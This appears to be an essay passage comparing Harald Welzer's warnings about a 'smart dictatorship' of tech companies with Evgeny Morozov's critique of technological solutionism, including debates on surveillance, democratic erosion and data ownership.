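In the opening essay of the 2026 collection, Gerschewski uses "dictatorship" to mean political power exercised permanently and without control. Totalitarianism is a narrower term. Hannah Arendt considered its essence to be terror, joined to an ideology that is supposed to explain everything. Carl Joachim Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski added a mass party, a centrally directed economy, and monopolies on communication and weapons. By these standards, Gerschewski considers only North Korea totalitarian today, and with reservations.

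Welzer knew that Germany in 2016 had none of this. He said that the new totalitarianism does without uniforms, parades and violence and coexists peacefully with the state. But without terror, hardly anything is left of the concept except information, while the word still evokes the horror of the camps. "Dictatorship" fits a little better, since nobody elected the head of Facebook and users cannot remove him. Yet a dictator can make decisions that bind everyone in the country, including those who never signed up. Gerschewski also mentions "smart" authoritarian regimes, but he means states that use digital technology to perfect their surveillance, which is nearly the reverse of Welzer's usage.

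Others at the time chose more cautious wording. In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, Helbing, Frey and colleagues also used the word "dictatorship", but they warned that society was heading towards automation and remote control by algorithms, which could be right even if such control was still far off.

Much of the dispute is about whether the capacity to control people is already a form of control. Maerz distinguishes the two. The big platforms hold more data than any government agency, but she thinks that whether this becomes an infrastructure of surveillance depends mainly on politics. Welzer could answer with the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with him at will, even if it never happens, as with a slave who has a kind master. This seems to me the best defence of the book's alarm, but it supports the word "domination"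 rather than "dictatorship". Courts and parliaments can remedy domination by making the companies answerable for their power, without abolishing them.

Surveillance can also do damage even when no one uses it in dramatic ways. In a study of 115 democracies between 2000 and 2023, Maerz found that civil liberties were weaker where states monitored social media or accessed personal data, even at low intensity. This correlation cannot fully show which came first, and it concerns governments, not companies, but it counts against the view that collected data are harmless until a tyrant takes power.

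### Waiting for a change of regime

Welzer said in the mid-2010s that he himself had long thought things were not so bad as long as the state remained under the rule of law. Then he began to wonder whether the system might change through people's relations with one another while the regime stayed in place. In 2021 he repeated that waiting for a change of regime might be the mistake.

Research on how democracies fail partly supports Welzer. Felix Wiebrecht, writing in the same collection as Maerz, shows that coups and invasions have become less common. In this century antidemocratic leaders usually win a fairly free election and then gradually weaken courts, media and electoral rules while appearing to act legally. This happened in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, without military force. Welzer was therefore right that a democracy can dissolve from inside, and he said so before the idea was commonplace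 in Germany. But in Wiebrecht's cases elected politicians were responsible. Hungarian voters have since removed Orbán's party from government, which would be hard to explain if they had already lost the ability to resist.

### How readers took the book

Hesse is the most sympathetic of the book's academic readers. He accepts that the change to a smart dictatorship is under way and calls many users accomplices in their own surveillance. He describes the new rulers as commercial, largely invisible and therefore almost impossible to attack. Welzer, by contrast, had said he had no difficulty naming the opponents, and had named Google, Amazon and Uber.

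Hesse then goes well beyond the book. He imagines a future in which a caste of data priests announces that machines have taken over, and elections continue on the Iranian model, with the machines as the final authority. He proposes, among other countermeasures, that the state check private universities, research institutes and think tanks for compatibility with democratic principles, and close them if necessary. A government with that power could do more harm to a free society than most of the companies he criticises.

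Ecker's review was mostly unfavourable. She found parts of the book useful, especially its advice about security gaps, and agreed that people now have fewer places to hide than they had even under Hitler or Stalin. But she thought that Welzer repeated himself and became tendentious, and that he was wrong to say data stay online forever, since researchers often find that material has vanished or that no machine can read it. Her main objection was that smart dictatorships existed inside democracies before information technology. This makes the book much less novel, but it oddly accepts the term "dictatorship", which a political scientist would dispute first.

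### What Welzer took back

In September 2021 Clarissa Henning suggested to Welzer that his book described a totalitarianism that already existed. He answered that he would perhaps no longer put it so dramatically, and that he was far from saying "we now live in a totalitarian society". He said he had meant the book to show the potential for one. He compared digitalisation with ecology, where societies had also taken a long time to treat a new problem as political.

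The book's wording leaves some room for this. It says that a new type of dictatorship "is emerging" and predicts the end of freedom if nobody fights it. In the same conversation, Welzer said that a society without privacy is a totalitarian system and no longer a democracy. His tone had changed more than his theory, since he kept most of the premises and withdrew only the conclusion. That position is consistent only if a good deal of privacy is left.

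Welzer now expressed much more confidence in democratic institutions. When an audience member asked whether digitalisation was too fast for democracy, he said that nothing was, that slowness protects a democracy from passing moods, and that West Germans had lived very well under this system for seventy years. He now saw a real dictatorship in China, whose social credit system he thought Stalin and Hitler would have envied. He overstated how complete that system was, since China has never given all its citizens a single score. When Henning asked whether the state should protect people from themselves, Welzer warned that totalitarian governments can use that argument too.

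In *Die vierte Gewalt* (2022), Welzer and the philosopher Richard David Precht criticised leading German newspapers and broadcasters for conformity and argued that they had picked up habits of outrage from social media. Their main targets were editors and reporters rather than platform owners.

### Companies against states

Technology owners are now closer to government than Welzer described in 2016. Maerz cites Elon Musk, the owner of X, who ran an office that made cuts across federal agencies, and the investor David Sacks, who became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. People whose companies receive government contracts were helping to write the rules for those companies. Maerz concludes that the United States is not yet a tech dictatorship, because elections take place and courts work, but that control over information, data and campaign money has shifted towards a small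 elite.

This looks more like a merger of state and company power than a transfer from states to companies. The merger was also less equal than it seemed, since Musk left the government after about 130 days and quarrelled publicly with Trump within a week, while Trump remained president.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than three trillion dollars to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That is several times Germany's annual federal budget, although the commitments stretch over many years. Spending on this scale gives the companies influence over energy policy, land use and research. It also ties them to places where governments issue permits and can change taxes.

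States have won against technology companies when they have tried hard enough. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a fine of 2.4 billion euros against Google for favouring its own shopping service. But the European Commission had imposed the fine seven years earlier, and Google's parent company earned about as much in ten days of 2024. Governments can also take the cruder step of shutting down the internet in a region, which no platform can overrule. Maerz notes that India has led the world in such shutdowns for years. She adds that Russia, Belarus, Vietnam and Singapore have cited Germany's 2017 law on deleting illegal posts as a model for much harsher laws of their own.

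The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, fits Welzer's scheme worst of all, because the company asked for a limit on surveillance and the state punished it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to security. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Another court had provided part of the protection that Welzer hopes for from institutions. In August,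 a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

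## Morozov's attack on solutionism and how Welzer's critique compares

Welzer mainly criticizes the technology companies for having too much power. Evgeny Morozov had attacked many of the same companies three years earlier, in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), but he started from their idea of what counts as a problem. The German edition is titled *Smarte neue Welt*, after *Schöne neue Welt*, the German title of Huxley's *Brave New World*.

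Morozov grew up in a mining town in Belarus and later worked for an NGO that promoted blogging and social networks in former Soviet countries. He told New Left Review in 2015 that governments there soon started hiring bloggers and manipulating online conversations, far more cleverly than the NGO had expected. His first book, *The Net Delusion*, was about this. His second is about democracies that turn to Google and Facebook for help with obesity, climate change or low voter turnout.

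Morozov calls the attitude behind this solutionism. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a May 2013 interview with him, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll quotes his book's definition, in which solutionists recast politics, public health, education and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. Often they identify the problem only after they have the tool. Morozov's example is Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's promise to rid the world of gatekeepers such as bookshops, publishers and professional reviewers. In Morozov's view, these gatekeepers came to look like a problem only because Amazon had the means to remove them.

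The book's second target is internet-centrism, which means treating "the Internet" as one thing with its own logic and drawing lessons from it for everything else. An internet-centrist might argue, for example, that because Wikipedia works without a conventional editorial hierarchy, perhaps politics could work without parties. Morozov admits that he once found this kind of thinking thrilling. He accepts that the cables and protocols exist, but not that anything necessarily follows from them. In the late 1970s there were about a dozen global networks, including ones for payments and travel bookings, and one became dominant only after years of work in standards committees. People who warn that a law would "break the Internet" leave out the companies and states that run it.

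### A bin that awards points

BinCam is a kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid, built by designers in Britain and Germany. Morozov explained how it works in a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). When someone closes the lid, the phone photographs what they have just thrown away. Freelancers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judge whether the person recycled correctly. The photo and verdict then go to the person's Facebook profile, where friends compete for points.

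Suppose a student starts sorting her rubbish more carefully because of this. She used to recycle sometimes because she thought it was right, but now she does it because she is two points behind her flatmate. Morozov told Schüll that players can do well without knowing why recycling is a good idea, as long as they know that points are good. When the student passes litter on the pavement, where there is no camera, her old reason for recycling would apply, but the points give her no reason to pick it up. If the points have replaced her old reason, the bin has improved one habit and weakened the motive for many others, and designers who measure only what goes into the bin will think it a success.

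Morozov makes the same argument about a proposal to give voters points for checking in at the polling station with their phones. The Luxembourg magazine forum (2014) highlights his example of Freerice, a quiz from the UN's World Food Programme in which correct answers earn rice for hungry people. He argues that players' wish for a high score replaces the wish to give.

This is plausible, but it depends on the points replacing an older motive, which someone who never recycled does not have. The best-known evidence for Morozov's mechanism comes from day-care centres in Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When some centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. They seem to have treated the fine as a price, and their sense of obligation did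 not return. BinCam fits Morozov's argument less well. Its designers reported in 2012 that users thought more about their waste, partly because they felt guilty in front of the others. In that small trial, competition apparently stirred the moral feelings that Morozov expected it to replace, although nobody checked what the users did about litter.

Morozov also makes an argument that does not depend on psychology. He told Schüll he worries that apps for better living regulate the citizen while leaving industry alone. A food company that prints calories on every packet can say it has done its part and keep using as much sugar as before. The companies that make the apps also benefit, because politicians will hesitate to restrict Google's data collection if they think Google is about to solve obesity.

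### The exchange with Manjoo

Farhad Manjoo, then Slate's technology columnist, lived in Palo Alto and did not recognise the place Morozov described. In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, the first letter of their exchange, Manjoo (2013) complained that Morozov made grand claims with little evidence of harm and believed the industry's marketing more readily than the industry did. Morozov's book attacks a "smart kitchen" whose cameras correct the cook, which Manjoo found was a doctoral student's experiment, described in a four-page paper as a proof of concept. Manjoo argued that Apple, the Valley's most profitable company, just wanted to sell people things and had no interest in making them more efficient or improving politics.

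In a second letter in Slate, Manjoo counted almost 60 mentions of the media theorist Clay Shirky in the book, but only three of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Steve Jobs appears seven times, as often as Manjoo. Manjoo also pointed out that Morozov, who objects to generalisations about "the Internet", generalises freely about "Silicon Valley".

In his closing letter, *Morozov: Tech Journalism Must Be More Than Gadget Reviews*, Morozov conceded that he tended to lump things together in this case, but said no financial journalist would get so upset about the label "Wall Street". He said he quoted few executives because most of them "have nothing to say", and that his real target was a way of thinking that writers like Shirky had spread among policymakers. He suspected that if he asked Manjoo how to design a smart bin, the answer would be "Just as the market wants it."

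Manjoo was right about the evidence. A book that warns of threats to human freedom needs more than prototypes, and Morozov's defence shifts from what companies do to what commentators believe. But Manjoo's predictions have held up poorly. In the letters, Manjoo dismissed serious self-tracking as a pastime for "weirdos" in newspaper trend stories and presented Apple as the main counterexample. Two years later Apple began selling a watch that prompts its wearers to stand up and gives them awards for exercise. Apple still just wanted to sell products, and it had found that people would buy solutionist ones.

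Schüll had a better objection, which was that Morozov had relied on the manifestos of the Quantified Self movement, whose members measure their own lives in detail. When she asked him about meeting these people, he said, "I can't stand them!" Schüll had spent time with them and found them playful and full of doubt about their numbers.

The writer Tom Slee is more sympathetic. He treats solutionism and internet-centrism as two sides of a single ideology and thinks Morozov describes it very well, but he finds the critique scattershot, an erudite list of ways technology might go wrong. Slee offers the thesis he finds missing. He calls solutionism "central planning by another name", because the entrepreneur designs a network, reduces the people in it to followers of simple rules, and adjusts their incentives when the result disappoints. His example is Airbnb's Brian Chesky, who complained that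 he could not negotiate separately with 30,000 cities. Slee's account explains better than Morozov's why people who praise bottom-up order can end up imposing one scheme on everybody.

Chakrabortty (2013), in *What happens when engineers run the world?*, accused Morozov of internet-centrism himself, because Morozov paid so little attention to the politics that had made engineers influential. Morozov later more or less agreed. By 2015 he was complaining that critics treated Silicon Valley as a historical force separate from finance and the state.

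### Trivial and non-trivial problems

It is unclear whether Welzer took anything from Morozov. In the 2021 LfDI Baden-Württemberg conversation, he referred to Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and to the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer, but never to Morozov. The notes to the opening pages of Welzer's book do not cite Morozov either. Welzer could easily have read the argument in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, which Morozov wrote for in those years, but without a citation, a resemblance between their ideas does not show influence.

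Welzer comes closest to Morozov in the sixth chapter, where he separates trivial problems, such as turning up the heating or buying milk, from non-trivial ones, such as climate change. In 2021 he applied the same test to transport. He said that the self-driving cars promised by "the Elon Musks of this world" solve none of our ecological or transport problems, but that software for organising on-call buses could save resources and make life easier for passengers.

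Welzer and Morozov make nearly opposite complaints. Welzer thinks the companies waste their abilities on things that never troubled anyone. Morozov begins his book by saying that Silicon Valley has "many sins" but that "lack of ambition" is not one of them, and he worries that the companies treat obesity and voting as if they were as simple as buying milk. Garbage is a serious problem by Welzer's standard, so his complaint gives him no reason to object to BinCam. A fridge that orders milk fits his complaint better than Morozov's, since nobody has a civic motive for buying milk.

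Both ideas are hard to apply in some cases. Welzer considers a voice-controlled thermostat trivial, but it can give someone who is paralysed independence. "Solutionism" can be stretched to cover any policy. A reader commenting on Slee's essay asked whether a stimulus in a recession, or more counselling at a college after a suicide, was solutionism too. Morozov could reply that recessions were a problem before anyone had a stimulus to offer. That answer works well for Amazon and the bookshops but less well for the bin, because people worried about waste long before there were smartphones.

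Morozov and Welzer agree about who gets to define the problem. Morozov's solutionists and Welzer's friendly world-improvers never ask whether anyone wanted the improvement. This seems to me the most useful part of both critiques, because it applies to elections as well as fridges.

### Digitalisation as one thing

Morozov would probably object to Welzer's favourite term, "digital transformation". He asked Manjoo what "digital" meant in the phrase "the digital world", and said he did not believe in a digital world separate from an analogue one. Welzer told Brink that digital transformation is an ecosystem whose parts do not work independently, and that it is largely unsteered. Welzer applied the term to working from home, search advertising and the detection of tumours.

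Welzer certainly lumps digital technologies together. He also came close to giving digitalisation a logic of its own in his 2017 essay, where he quoted the view that every device is its use. But in 2021 he insisted that digitalisation is not fate and that a tool's effects depend on how people use it, which is almost Morozov's position.

Lumping these developments together still weakens Welzer's argument. Brink replied that works councils were already negotiating agreements that forbid employers to analyse their staff's behaviour, so someone was steering the change in that area. Morozov told Schüll that there can be no general ethics of algorithms, only an ethics for a particular field, because policing and medicine raise different questions. Welzer makes such distinctions when he gives examples, but not when he speaks of the transformation as a whole. In his defence, some of the connections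 are real. Morozov himself described how Google brought its services under a single privacy policy so that it could combine people's YouTube activity with their email and calendars.

### Welzer's remedies

In the mid-2010s Welzer advised people to keep using cash and to deal with one another directly. One person who pays cash for bread protects very little of her privacy, since her phone still records her location. Paying cash matters more if many people do it, because shops stop accepting cash when hardly anyone uses it. Many shops in Sweden have already stopped, and people who need to pay in cash can no longer buy from them.

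The disruption his book recommends seems, judging by the heading "More data please!", to mean flooding the companies with data instead of withholding it. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random searches to hide the real ones, works this way. In 2010 two computer scientists, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena, showed that ordinary machine learning could still pick out many of the real searches. Flooding also takes effort, and Welzer thinks most people won't even give up an app.

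Morozov's private defence is to lock his phone and internet cable in a safe with a time lock, along with the screwdrivers he could use to open it. When Schüll asked how this differed from the gadgets he attacks, he admitted that it was "like a gated community at the level of my self". The same criticism applies to Welzer's tactics of paying in cash and giving false data if they lead to nothing larger.

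By 2021 Welzer wanted to restrain data companies mainly through law. He complained that regulators were always chasing the latest product, and proposed one rule for all products: data belong to the person they come from, and private companies may not appropriate them. For public purposes such as health administration, he suggested that a trustee hold the data and decide who may use them and for what. The European Health Data Space, an EU law of 2025, goes some way towards this. Public bodies will decide on applications to use patients' records for research, and the law bans using the records for advertising. But companies can apply too, which Welzer would presumably dislike.

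Welzer also helped set up the Council for Digital Ecology (*Rat für digitale Ökologie*), which began at his foundation Futurzwei around the start of the pandemic. Its members come from computer science, media studies, economics and the social sciences. They write position papers, including one on sustainable digitalisation, and hold public conversations. The council has no powers, so its influence depends on politicians reading what it writes. It wants to make "digital sovereignty" a political issue, by which Welzer means that citizens should control what others know about them and do with that knowledge. He complained that the parties in the 2021 election campaign had discussed little except faster broadband.

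### Morozov's turn to ownership

In 2013 Morozov suggested modest remedies, including boards to audit algorithms and "erratic appliances" that make people think about a system without pushing them towards one answer. Two years later he told New Left Review that he no longer spent much time on better ways to regulate Google and was instead asking who should own the infrastructure and the data.

Morozov saw three options for personal data. Companies could go on collecting everything, citizens could own their data and sell them, or citizens could own their data without being able to sell them. He preferred the third option, under which companies would pay a licence fee and see only certain attributes of the data. The state would enforce the rules but would not have to run the system. He thought a European Google would be pointless because a better search algorithm can't compete with a company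 that has all the data.

Morozov (2018), in *Silicon Valley oder die Zukunft des digitalen Kapitalismus*, extended the argument to AI. He expected companies to stop giving services away in return for advertising and start selling AI built on the data they had collected. Google was then helping Britain's National Health Service detect kidney disease for free, and he predicted that it would start charging once hospitals depended on the service. He called for a different system of data ownership, a national AI strategy, and closer checks on the agreements public bodies sign. He was right that companies would sell AI, but premature in expecting them to move away from advertising, which still brought in about three quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company in 2024.

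By the time of Eurozine's *Big Tech* (2020), Morozov was arguing that technology must be in public hands. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), he rejected the feudal vocabulary that Welzer also uses, saying that these companies still invest and compete like capitalists. In his essay *The AI We Deserve* (2024), he called for technology that helps people explore without a fixed goal.

Morozov's latest position has drawn criticism from the left. *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, a reply to him in The Ideas Letter, says he now thinks that a democratic investment system which asks in advance what a technology is for would stop people from discovering what AI is for. The reply objects that money is scarce. Small community experiments cost little, but a city that builds its own AI systems has to give up something else. Morozov's view also fits poorly with his earlier attack on companies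 for having tools before they had problems to solve, though it does fit his old liking for erratic appliances. He might say that citizens who explore a tool differ from a company that sells them its purpose, but someone still has to pay for that exploration.

Public ownership also conflicts with Welzer's oldest worry. Morozov suggested in 2015 that buses and trains would run better if planners knew where everybody was. He ruled out compulsory electronic bracelets and wanted the system kept free of intelligence agencies. But a record of everyone's movements would have doomed the people in hiding whose survival inspired Welzer's book, and a later government could abolish the safeguards and keep the record. Welzer's health trustees would pose the same danger, though their data would be less revealing if the law kept each collection separate.

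### Would owning data change anything?

In 2021, Welzer gave several answers to whether people could sell their data. He said that no data should be a tradable good, then wondered what price data might have and what he would get for his. Finally, he called trading data "questionable" and compared data to air, which nobody should take as private property. But nobody owns air, so the comparison conflicts with his claim that his data belong to him.

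The choice matters because of his own view that users know the risks and don't care. If he is right, they would sell their data as readily as they now click "accept", and the companies would have the same data under contract. Users would also earn little, since Facebook's revenue in 2021 was about 41 dollars per user worldwide, and a company could not pay much even if it handed over all of that. Morozov cited an MIT survey, whose method he thought open to challenge, in which people wanted an average of 17,000 to 18,000 euros to do without Google's search, YouTube and maps for a year, so most people would probably choose the services over such a small payment.

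Those who did sell their data for the money would mostly be poor. In 2023 Kenyans queued to let Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scan their irises in exchange for about 50 dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, until Kenya's government suspended the project. Morozov also objects that selling data, as Jaron Lanier had proposed, would lead people to treat every thought and feeling as something they might sell.

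A right that nobody can sell, like the right to vote, avoids these problems, but people could still give their data away in return for a free service, roughly as they do now. The law would have to forbid some of these exchanges even when the user agrees, and the ban would then achieve what Welzer expects ownership to achieve. Individual ownership also fits the data badly. A message has a sender and a recipient, and a company can guess a good deal about someone who sold nothing from the records of similar people who did. Morozov's collective version handles this better, since a community can set terms for all the data. But it needs a government willing to take the data from the companies, and he said in 2015 that Europe had no political will to do this.
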